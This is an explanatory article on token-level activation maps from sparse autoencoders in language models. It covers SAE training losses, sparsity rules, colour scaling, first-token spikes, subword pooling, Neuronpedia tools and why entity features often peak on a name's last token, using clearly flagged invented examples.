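# Token-level activation maps: finding where a learned concept is active in a sentence

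## Tokens, internal vectors and learned features

A token-level activation map shows how strongly one learned feature of a language model is active at each token of a text. Most tools display these values as coloured highlighting over the words. For example, an informed reader would recognise that "The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation" is about monetary policy, though the sentence contains neither "monetary" nor "policy". The model's output does not show at which words, if any, a concept like that is active inside the model, so researchers draw activation maps to find out.

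Language models read text as tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Split in the simplest way, the sentence has ten.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | Federal | Reserve | raised | interest | rates | to | fight | inflation | . |

A real tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may split the sentence differently, and it often breaks rarer words into several pieces. No published map of this sentence was found, so all activation values given for it are invented for illustration.

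### One vector for each position

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists the open model Qwen3-8B as having 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The ten tokens therefore produce 360 vectors, one per token after each layer, and each map covers the vectors from a single layer.

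Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector at position *t* changes from one layer to the next like this:

$$x_t^{\text{new}} = x_t^{\text{old}} + \text{attention}_t + \text{MLP}_t$$

This running sum is the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention connects positions. It computes a weight for each position it can draw on, then adds a weighted mix of the information stored there. Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, compares this arrangement to the tape of a computing machine. MLPs rewrite one place on the tape without reading the others, although they can use information that attention has already moved there.

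In a model that generates text from left to right, attention can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, which limits what a map can show at each token. Only the vector at the full stop can draw on the entire sentence. The vector at "Federal" contains information only from "The Federal", so it can't reflect whether "Reserve", "Court" or "Bureau" comes next. At "interest", the available text is "The Federal Reserve raised interest", which could still continue "in the scheme among smaller banks". The next token resolves the ambiguity, but the vector at "interest" doesn't change.

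In the earliest layers, a vector mostly reflects its own token. In later layers, according to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), attention has probably consolidated information from other tokens, so a vector represents a stretch of text ending at its position. An activation at "rates" in a middle layer is therefore better read as a response to "The Federal Reserve raised interest rates" than to the single word.

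### Why single neurons make poor units

The obvious place to look for "monetary policy" is a neuron, one of the numbers an MLP computes on the way to its output. Some neurons are easy to interpret, but many are not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A map of one would highlight words for several unrelated reasons, and readers couldn't tell from the highlighting which reason applied.

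One likely cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more at almost right angles. Features whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere with each other. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one feature will also activate others to some lesser extent. If the cosine between two directions is 0.1, a feature present at strength 10 shows up along the other direction at strength 1. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once, and a feature such as one for central banks is absent from most text.

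A neuron may come to have several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token correctly and splits its prediction evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower. The team had tried building models with very sparse neurons, down to one active at a time, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

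Researchers disagree about how far neurons fall short. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states the opposing view in its title. But the usual response has been to look for directions instead of neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, state the underlying assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors. On that view, "monetary policy" would be a direction, and its strength at "rates" would be how much of that direction the vector at "rates" contains.

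### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they train a small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find candidates. They train it on vectors collected from a language model, which they leave unchanged. The idea comes from sparse coding and dictionary learning, which researchers have worked on for decades, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026). Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. developed it into the form that led to today's activation maps.

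An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes a vector *x* and computes one activation for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights as long as *x*, the dot product measures how well *x* matches it, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results by zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

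Each $d_i$ is a direction in the model's vector space, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant that is the same for all inputs. At "rates" the result might be 6.0 times a direction for monetary policy, plus 2.5 times one for plural nouns, plus 1.2 times one for news reports, with tens of thousands of other features at zero. (These numbers and features are invented.)

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of vectors:

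$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty, on the right, adds a term for every active feature in proportion to its activation. Without a penalty of this kind, the problem would have no useful answer, since a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in endless ways. Each term includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction. Templeton and colleagues point out that without this factor, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, while rebuilding exactly the same vector.

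The number λ sets how much the total feature strength counts in the loss relative to the reconstruction error. Suppose, with directions of length 1, that one feature at strength 6 rebuilds a vector with an error of 1.0, and three features at strengths 4, 4 and 3 rebuild it with an error of 0.2. At λ = 0.5 the losses are 4.0 and 5.7, so the single feature has the lower loss. At λ = 0.1 they are 1.6 and 1.3, so the three features have the lower loss. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different values of λ can therefore divide the same vector differently, and a map depends on the dictionary as well as on the model.

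The autoencoder's loss doesn't refer to words, meanings or the next token, and the autoencoder processes each position's vector separately. If a monetary-policy feature fires at "rates" in this sentence but not at "rates" in "hotel rates", the two vectors must already differ, and attention must have produced the difference.

### From the first dictionaries to current ones

Bricken and colleagues studied a toy transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, though they trained on 8 billion vectors. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and took their vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model. Their dictionaries held between one million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. This is enough to be useful,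 but up to about a third of the variation may not appear in any feature's map.

Current dictionaries mostly keep the encoder and decoder and change the way they enforce sparsity. The older penalty has a side effect: at λ = 0.5, lowering an activation from 6.0 to 5.9 saves 0.05, so training pushes activations below the values that would rebuild the vector best. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead penalise the count of active features:

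$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The last term, the L0 penalty, is the same for an activation of 6.0 as for one of 0.6. Each feature has its own learned threshold, below which the encoder sets it to zero. The released dictionaries use a variant of this loss that pushes the number of active features towards a chosen target. For most purposes, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream dictionaries of about 262,000 features with 30 to 60 active at a time. It also mentions that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs.

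The Qwen Team instead use Top-k, which keeps the 50 or 100 largest activations at each position and zeroes the rest. A feature can therefore drop out of a map at some token just because enough other features were stronger there. Thresholds let the number of active features vary from token to token, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives as an advantage.

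| Dictionaries | Language model | Vectors taken from | Features per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | One-layer transformer | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Penalty on total activation |
| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Penalty on total activation |
| McDougall and colleagues (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B parameters | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, every layer | About 16,000 to 1 million | Threshold, with penalty on count |
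| Qwen Team (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | About 32,000 to 128,000 | Top-k, with k of 50 or 100 |

Activations at the start of a text need careful interpretation with any of these dictionaries. The Qwen Team filtered out vectors of extreme length during training, and found them most often at the first token of a sequence. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both generations of Gemma Scope leave out the special tokens that mark a text's start and end. Activations at these positions are hard to interpret because the dictionary had little or no training on such vectors.

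### Concept, feature and label

A map shows where a particular feature is active. "Monetary policy" is a label that someone has given that feature, so the map does not directly show where the concept of monetary policy is active.

A concept is a human category. In a position paper titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and describe it in ordinary language. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, which can be compared with the set of inputs that activate a learned unit to measure how poorly the two match. Whether a unit has one meaning or several then depends on the concepts chosen for the comparison. For example, a unit that fires on central banks and on interest rates has two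 meanings if those are listed as separate concepts, but one if the list has "monetary policy" instead.

A feature is a learned direction together with the encoder weights that compute its activation. Training gives it an index number but no name. The term is used inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons and parts of circuits as well as to SAE directions. McDougall and colleagues call what an SAE learns "latents" and reserve "features" for the conceptual units that supposedly make up the model's vectors. In work on activation maps, "feature" nearly always means one unit of an SAE. Whether such units are real parts of the model is contested.

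A feature's label is a guess, made after training, at the concept the feature represents. As Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a common method is to collect texts on which the feature fires and ask a language model what they have in common. The labels can be quite broad. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), a study of company earnings calls, uses one feature labelled "topics related to regulations and their impact on the economy" and another for economic supply dynamics.

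Suppose a feature labeled "monetary policy" fires at "Reserve" and at "rates". It might respond to monetary policy, to anything financial, including mortgage rates, or to the style of business news. The example sentence fits all of these, so its map can't distinguish between them, and correcting the label later would not change the activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a definition by Freiesleben that sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction. Even a good fit between label and activations would meet only the first condition, which is the only one a map bears on.

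### Two similar-looking pictures

An attention pattern can also be displayed as shading over a sentence, but it shows how heavily one position draws on each of the others and does not directly show what information those positions hold. A review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* notes that models sometimes gather information about the wider context into a single token for later layers to use. Heavy attention to "Reserve" may therefore not concern the word itself.

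An input-attribution heatmap scores each input token by its influence on an output. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) describes gradient-based versions as measuring how changes in the input affect that output. "Raised" could score high on such a heatmap because replacing it with "cut" would change what the model predicts next, even if a monetary-policy feature had zero activation on the same word.

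## How an activation map is computed and drawn

Computing a map takes one run of the model and one dot product per token. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into tokens.
2. Run the model on the tokens and save the vector at every position, at one chosen layer.
3. Apply one feature's encoder to each saved vector.
4. Write the resulting activations in token order. This row of numbers is the map.
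5. Divide the numbers by some maximum, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
6. Colour each token by its scaled number, usually from white to a dark shade.

The model, the dictionary and the text determine the numbers in an activation map, but the same numbers can look quite different depending on the scale and colours that whoever draws the map chooses.

### The encoder, worked by hand

Take an invented model whose vectors have three numbers instead of thousands, and an invented feature for the Federal Reserve. Its encoder has weights *w* = (1, 0, 2) and offset *b* = −1, so the activation at position *t* is

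$$a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x_t + b)$$

At "Reserve" the vector is (3, 1, 3). The dot product is 1×3 + 0×1 + 2×3 = 9, and the offset reduces it to 8.

| Token | Vector | Dot product | With offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (−1, 0, 0.5) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Federal | (1, 2, 0.3) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reserve | (3, 1, 3) | 9 | 8 | 8.0 |
| raised | (0.5, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The second weight is zero, so the 2 in the middle of the vector for "Federal" doesn't affect this feature, though it may affect others. Because of the offset, the feature fires only if the dot product exceeds 1. ReLU then sets every negative result to zero, so a blank token in a map could have been just below the threshold or far below it. "Reserve" gets a much higher value than "Federal" here because the model has processed the whole name only once it reaches "Reserve".

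Some encoders, such as the one Bricken and colleagues use, subtract the decoder's constant vector from *x* before taking the dot product. This shifts all of a feature's results by the same amount before ReLU, so omitting it when recomputing a map may add faint activations that shouldn't be there or remove some that should.

Repeating the calculation for the other tokens, and for two more invented features, gives this map of the example sentence:

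| Feature | The | Federal | Reserve | raised | interest | rates | to | fight | inflation | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 0 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest rates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monetary policy | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The upper two rows concentrate most of their activation on one token, while the monetary-policy row spreads over eight.

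A real dictionary produces a far bigger table. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of language models, has a page for a feature labeled "references to inflation and actions related to interest rates by the Federal Reserve". The feature is one of 16,384 in a dictionary for layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the dictionary's file name lists an average of 113 active features per token. A table for ten tokens would therefore have 163,840 cells, roughly 1,100 of them above zero.

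Most rows would be blank. The Federal Reserve feature has an activation density of 0.2%, meaning it fires on one token in 500, so it has at most about a 2% chance of firing anywhere in a random ten-token passage. Over enough text, though, nearly every feature fires. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran a dictionary of 131,072 features over an English corpus of 252,284 tokens, and 130,246 of the features fired at least once.

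### Thresholds and competing features

The invented map uses plain ReLU. Gemma 2's dictionaries apply a threshold θ instead, with a function called JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold θ to 0 and leaves larger values unchanged. With θ = 1, "Federal" drops from 0.6 to 0 and disappears from the map, while "Reserve" stays at 8.0 and "raised" at 1.5. Without the threshold, the offset would have to fall to −1.6 to remove "Federal", which would also reduce "Reserve" to 7.4 and "raised" to 0.9.

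A blank token may have a nonzero result that is below the feature's threshold. If the threshold is 1, for example, a blank token could have a result of 0.9. Because thresholds differ between features, blank tokens in two rows may have results of different sizes.

With top-k selection, a feature's value also depends on the other features. Suppose the dictionary keeps only the two largest activations at each position. At "raised", the three invented features have values of 3.5 (monetary policy), 1.5 (Federal Reserve) and 1.0 (interest rates), so the interest-rate feature goes to zero. Now suppose the sentence begins "Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve raised", and a feature for news reports reaches 2.0 at "raised" while the other values stay the same. The Federal Reserve feature is now third, so its value also becomes zero, even though its match with the vector hasn't changed.

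A single row of a Top-k map can't be computed by itself. ReLU and JumpReLU require only that feature's weights, offset and threshold, but Top-k requires comparing the values of all features at a position before any of them is final. Real dictionaries keep far more than two features per position, so this competition rarely removes a strong peak. It mostly affects the weak values around a peak, where a difference between two texts may have nothing to do with the feature of interest.

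### Which layer, and where in it

With ordinary sparse autoencoders, each layer has its own dictionary, so a feature from one layer can't be mapped at another. The Federal Reserve feature above is number 12639 at layer 10, and number 12639 at layer 20 would be an unrelated feature. Comparing layers requires finding a feature at the second layer that seems to correspond, and any difference between the two maps could then come from the model or from the two dictionaries.

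The choice of layer matters because later layers take in more of the preceding text. A search on the phrase "interest rates" would probably turn up more features for the individual words at layer 2 than at layer 20. Neuronpedia lets users restrict a search to chosen layers to make this kind of comparison. Its documentation includes a search on the title tokens in a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, across all layers of a dictionary set for GPT-2. The first result is a feature that activates on "Great", which suggests that it responds to the word rather than the novel.

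A layer also has several points where a vector can be taken, such as the output of attention or the residual stream after the layer has added to it. Lin (2026) counts 34 standard points in *Introducing*, the announcement of interp-engine, a program that now runs Neuronpedia's computations. An encoder gives sensible results only at the point where it was trained. If it is applied anywhere else, it still returns numbers, and these can produce a plausible-looking map.

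### Scale and colour

Dividing each activation by the feature's highest activation in the sentence gives even a weak peak the full colour. The alternative is to divide by the feature's highest activation in a large corpus. The corpus maxima in this table are invented, like the activations.

| Feature | Peak in the sentence | Highest in the corpus | Colour, sentence scale | Colour, corpus scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
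| Federal Reserve | 8.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Interest rates | 7.0 | 20 | 100% | 35% |
| Monetary policy | 6.5 | 26 | 100% | 25% |

The sentence scale is better for finding where a feature is most active, but it can be very misleading about how active it is. In "The Federal Court ruled", the Federal Reserve feature would still have an activation of 0.6 at "Federal", because the model has read the same two tokens up to that point. If the rest of the row is zero, the sentence scale colours "Federal" as darkly as it coloured "Reserve" earlier. The corpus scale gives it 6%, which most readers would see as white.

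The corpus scale has a weakness too, because one extreme text can set the maximum and make every ordinary text look pale. On this scale, the monetary-policy feature has only 12% colour at "Reserve", so a reader could easily miss that it fires there. The simplest remedy is to print the numbers next to the colours, along with both maxima.

Comparing several features on one scale also requires checking the length of each feature's direction. Bricken and colleagues give every feature a direction of length 1, so an activation of 8 contributes a vector of length 8 to the reconstruction. If a dictionary allows other lengths, an activation of 4 along a direction of length 2 contributes just as much, so ranking the features' contributions by activation alone would give the wrong order.

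Some displays mark tokens as either active or not. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, prepares texts this way for language models that write feature labels, putting delimiters around the most active tokens. The marking can be limited to tokens above some fraction of the text's maximum activation. Earlier work had given the labelling model a list of all tokens with their activation values. The marked version is easier to read, but a cut-off at half the maximum would leave only "Reserve" marked in the Federal Reserve row and only "rates" in the interest-rate row. In the monetary-policy row, it would drop "Reserve", at 3.0, and keep "raised", at 3.5, so the concept would seem to start one token later than it does.

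One colour is enough for a sparse autoencoder with ReLU, which has no negative activations, but some units have meaningful activations of both signs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a dashboard for a small OpenAI model of Python code that has such units. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for", and its strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted". The dashboard shows the two sets side by side, with a separate label for each.

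### Spikes on the first token

Activations at the special marker that opens a text can be very large. They can "drown out other results" in Neuronpedia's search, so it has a switch to hide them (Lin, 2025, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*).

Suppose the Federal Reserve feature had a value of 80 at such a marker. On the sentence scale, "Reserve" would drop from full colour to 10%, and the reader would see one dark marker followed by ten nearly white tokens. The feature's mean over the text would rise from 1.01 to about 8.2, almost entirely because of the marker, which the writer didn't type.

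Hiding the marker may not be enough, because in some models the extreme vectors fall on the first ordinary word. Putting a neutral sentence in front of the text is a quick check. If the spike moves to the new first word, it comes from the position rather than the word's meaning.

Features that respond to the start of a text can also appear in analyses where they aren't wanted. Tatsat and Shater list 15 top features for the financial domain with their mean activations. One, with a mean of 0.86, has a label describing attention from the beginning-of-sequence marker to the first token. Neuronpedia's search can hide such features by filtering on activation density, since they fire in nearly every text, but the filter also hides meaningful features that are common.

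### Joining subwords into words

Anyone who wants one value per word has to decide how to combine the values of a split word's pieces.

Bondielli and colleagues matched tokens to words by character position in their study of parts of speech, because linguists had annotated their corpus word by word. A token that runs from *s* up to *e* belongs to a word that runs from $t_{\text{start}}$ up to $t_{\text{end}}$ when $s < t_{\text{end}}$ and $e > t_{\text{start}}$. In the example sentence, counting from zero, "inflation" runs from 51 up to 60. If a tokenizer split it into "infl" (51 to 55) and "ation" (55 to 60), both tokens would belong to the word, but the full stop, which starts at 60, would not.

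The study then uses the leftmost token's activations for the whole word. The stated reasons are that the word's identity first becomes available to the model at that token, and that averaging could dilute the relevant activations with those of the later tokens.

The leftmost rule is questionable for a model that processes text from left to right, because at "infl" the word could still turn out to be "inflammation". If the monetary-policy feature had an activation of 1.0 at "infl" and 6.5 at "ation", the leftmost rule would give "inflation" a value of 1.0, and the sentence's peak would move to "rates". The average, 3.75, would also move the peak, and only the maximum would keep it at "inflation". If the leftmost rule were extended to the two-word name "Federal Reserve", it would give 0.6 instead of 8.0.

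In real data, even a single feature can peak at either the first or the last token of a word. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has published the token-by-token values behind a feature dashboard for GPT-2. The table uses four words from this data, three of them from the hashtag "#UnlikelyDebateGuests". Some values are negative, so they are not ReLU outputs.

| Word | Values by token | Leftmost | Maximum | Mean |
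|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puigdemont | Pu 4.08, ig 1.08, dem 1.54, ont 0.38 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 1.77 |
| Guests | Gu 4.22, ests 0.34 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 2.28 |
| Debate | Deb 0.03, ate 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Unlikely | Unlike −0.78, ly 1.17 | −0.78 | 1.17 | 0.19 |

The leftmost rule works well for "Puigdemont" and "Guests", where averaging dilutes the peak, as Bondielli and colleagues feared, but the rule misses the peak completely for "Debate" and "Unlikely". "Unlikely" is especially awkward for a study of grammar because its first token, "Unlike", is usually a preposition, and the model can't identify the word as an adjective until it processes "ly".

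Many common English words are single tokens, and all the rules give the same result for those, so the choice of rule may have little effect on the study's overall results. But for a map of rare words or foreign names, it seems safer to show the separate tokens so the reader can see where the peak is.

### Reducing a map to one number

Researchers who work with thousands of texts can't look at a map for each, so they often reduce every row to one number, which is usually called pooling. For the example sentence, the choice of pooling method determines which feature ranks highest.

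| Feature | Maximum | Mean | Tokens on which it fires | Value at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 8.0 | 1.01 | 3 | 0 |
| Interest rates | 7.0 | 1.10 | 4 | 0 |
| Monetary policy | 6.5 | 3.70 | 8 | 5.0 |

The Federal Reserve feature has the highest maximum, at 8.0, compared with 6.5 for monetary policy. Monetary policy has the highest mean, at 3.7, and the Federal Reserve feature has the lowest. Both rankings are valid, because the maximum favours a feature with one strong response and the mean favours one that stays active. The mean also depends on the length of the text. In a 100-token article that never returned to the subject, the Federal Reserve feature's mean would fall to about 0.1, while its maximum would still be 8.0.

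Users of search tools may make this choice without noticing. Neuronpedia's older search sorts features by their highest single activation, which would put the Federal Reserve feature first. The token search that Lin introduced in 2025 sorts by the number of tokens on which a feature fires, which would put monetary policy first. In Lin's demonstration, a text about the Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. The older search can also rank features by their sum over chosen tokens. Even if a user chooses "interest" and "rates", the monetary-policy feature ranks above the interest-rate feature, with a sum of 10.5 against 9.5.

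None of these numbers include the token's position. The maximum would still be 8.0 if the peak were on "The", where it would suggest a first-token spike.

Tatsat and Shater, who work at the bank Barclays, provide a real example in a setting where the location would matter. To detect biased language in loan applications, they wrote sentences with biases about such things as gender, marital status and ethnicity, and looked for features with consistently high activations on them. They then scored texts by a "bias ratio", the percentage of bias-related features among all activated features. They give five results:

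| Loan text, shortened | Bias ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.405 | Flagged |
| Men more responsible with repayments than women | 0.395 | Flagged |
| Denied because of high default rates among female entrepreneurs | 0.364 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score | 0.283 | Approved |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.250 | Approved |

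The score ranks the texts sensibly and separates the three biased ones from the other two, but the meaning of the numbers is much less clear. A text only about income and debt still gets 0.25, so a quarter of its active features count as bias-related. Five sentences are also too few to estimate how often the score would be wrong on real applications.

The ratio doesn't show where in the text the evidence is. In the highest-scoring text, the bias-related features might activate on "single mother" or on "irregular income". A reviewer would want to know which, because a lender may have good reason to consider an applicant's income but not her marital status. Activation maps of the features behind the score would show this, and the data for them must already exist, because computing the ratio requires computing the activations first.

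The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to bias. In an invented example, a text has 40 active features, 10 of them bias-related, so its ratio is 0.25. A plainer text that activates the same 10 features and only 15 others has a ratio of 0.40. The first value would be in the range of the approved texts and the second in the range of the flagged ones, even though the bias-related features are identical. The ratio as defined also does not account for activation strength, so a feature at 0.6 counts as much as one at 8.0.

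In a different experiment, Tatsat and Shater do take strength into account. They add up the activations of two financial features and divide by the total activation of all features. If the result is below 20%, their system looks up financial documents before answering. This method counts strong activations more than faint ones, but it also discards position.

### From coloured characters to feature dashboards

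Researchers were colouring text by the activity of an internal unit before the transformer existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code. These networks read text one character at a time and carry information forward in memory cells, each holding a single number. To display a cell, the researchers coloured every character by the cell's value, squashed to lie between −1 (red) and +1 (blue).

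Some cells were easy to interpret from the colours. One started each line at a high value and declined with every character until the next line break, in effect measuring line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks or became more active as code was indented more deeply. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over at most 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones.

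OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reported a similar unit for a more abstract property, sentiment. The network was trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, yet one of its neurons contained almost all the information about whether a review was positive or negative. This made the neuron well suited to the same kind of display.

Colouring a text works well when someone has already found an interesting unit. With thousands of learned features, researchers also need to start from a feature and see which texts activate it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published displays for every feature in 90 dictionaries, showing texts that activate it and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. They also published displays of 25 texts, showing all the features active on each token.

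Today's dashboards mostly follow the feature-first design. Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features* describes the usual parts: a label (often written by a language model), coloured excerpts with the feature's highest activations, some statistics, and the output tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses. These parts don't always match well. On the page for the Federal Reserve feature, the promoted tokens include "Monetary", but an archaic spelling of "used" ranks above it.

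### Testing one's own text

The excerpts on a dashboard come from a fixed corpus, but Neuronpedia offers several ways to see where a concept is active in other sentences.

The most direct option is the test box on a feature's page, where a user can enter any text and see the feature's activation on each token. According to the documentation, every feature has a test box. To see a real counterpart to the invented map, a reader could start by entering the example sentence on the page for feature 12639.

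If a user has a text but no feature in mind, Neuronpedia can run the text through a model and return the features that respond most strongly. Neuronpedia says its searchable collection has over 50 million features and other vectors. Searching by token shows which features are active at each word, but covers only one dictionary at a time. According to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site has also had maps for 8.6 million individual neurons in nine models since November 2026. These maps make it easier to check whether a sparse autoencoder's feature is more interpretable than the neurons it was meant to improve on.

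Larger tests need a program, and Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* documents one request that returns a feature's activations for a single text and another that does this for a batch. Lin used the site's programming interface to test a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with "z". He submitted 427 such words from an English Scrabble list, and the feature fired on all of them. Showing that it responds *only* to those words would require testing words that begin with other letters.

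Neuronpedia gives each feature an identifier made up of the model, the dictionary and the feature's number. Anyone with this identifier and the same text can recompute the activations. To reproduce the map, they also need to know the scale, any cut-off for weak values and how the first token was treated.

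## Entities: why a name often peaks on its last token

In the invented map, the Federal Reserve feature rises from 0.6 at "Federal" to 8.0 at "Reserve", the first token at which the model has read the whole name. Features for names often peak on the last token in this way.

We need several premises beyond the activation peak to conclude that the model stores the Federal Reserve at "Reserve". Experiments support some of these premises much better than others.

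### The prefix rule

In a left-to-right model, the activation of a feature at position *t* is a function of the first *t* tokens and nothing else:

$$a_t = F(\text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_t)$$

If two texts begin with the same *t* tokens, every feature in every layer has the same activation at position *t* in both, apart from rounding errors. Minimal pairs, texts that differ in a single word, make the consequences easy to see.

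| First text | Second text | Tokens with identical activations | First possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve | The Federal Bureau | The, Federal | Reserve / Bureau |
| the central bank | the river bank | the | central / river |
| The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. | The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight recession. | The first eight | inflation / recession |

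Both phrases in the second pair end in "bank", but the activations on that word can differ because attention can bring in information from "central" or "river". If a supposed central-bank feature fires equally on both, it is probably responding to the word "bank".

In the third pair, changing "inflation" to "recession" can't alter any earlier activation. The interest-rate feature stays at 7.0 on "rates", and the monetary-policy feature can change only at the new word and the full stop. Earlier words may still change colour on the sentence scale. If the monetary-policy feature fell from 6.5 to 2.0 at the new word and stayed at 5.0 at the full stop, its peak would now be the 6.0 at "rates". The colour of "rates" would then go from 92% to 100%, even though its activation was the same.

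The rule limits the information available at a token, but the model can still predict the next word. After "Jerome Powell, who chairs the Federal", the word "Reserve" is very likely, so a Federal Reserve feature could already be strong at "Federal". The rule also doesn't force a feature to peak at "Reserve" instead of "raised", where the same information is still available.

Even "Reserve" may not complete the name, since the text could continue "Bank of St. Louis". *ToMMeR* (2025), a small detector that finds names from a model's internal vectors, uses one value for the last token of a possible name and another for the token after it.

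Researchers can get around the rule by repeating the text. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) feeds each sentence to the model twice and takes the vectors from the second copy. With the example sentence, the vector at "Federal" in the second copy could draw on "Reserve" in the first. The map would then show what the model can represent at "Federal" given the whole sentence, but not what it represents there when the sentence appears only once.

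### From a peak to a stored entity

The inference "the feature peaks on the last name token, so the model stores the entity there" depends on at least four premises:

1. The model merges the tokens of a name into one representation at the last token.
2. This representation contains information about the entity as well as its name.
3. The model uses the representation when it predicts something about the entity.
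4. The mapped feature tracks the entity and not just the word "Reserve".

None of these follows from the prefix rule, so each needs its own evidence.

### Merging tokens into words and names

The simplest case is a single word that the tokenizer has split. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 such words through Llama 2 7B, along with a matching set of nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens. They trained a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords using a single token's vector. It reached 89% accuracy on the last token but only 61% on the second-to-last token of longer words, where guessing would give 50%. Both tokens regularly occur with the same neighbours, so familiarity with common token sequences doesn't easily explain the gap. The vector seems to change when the word is complete.

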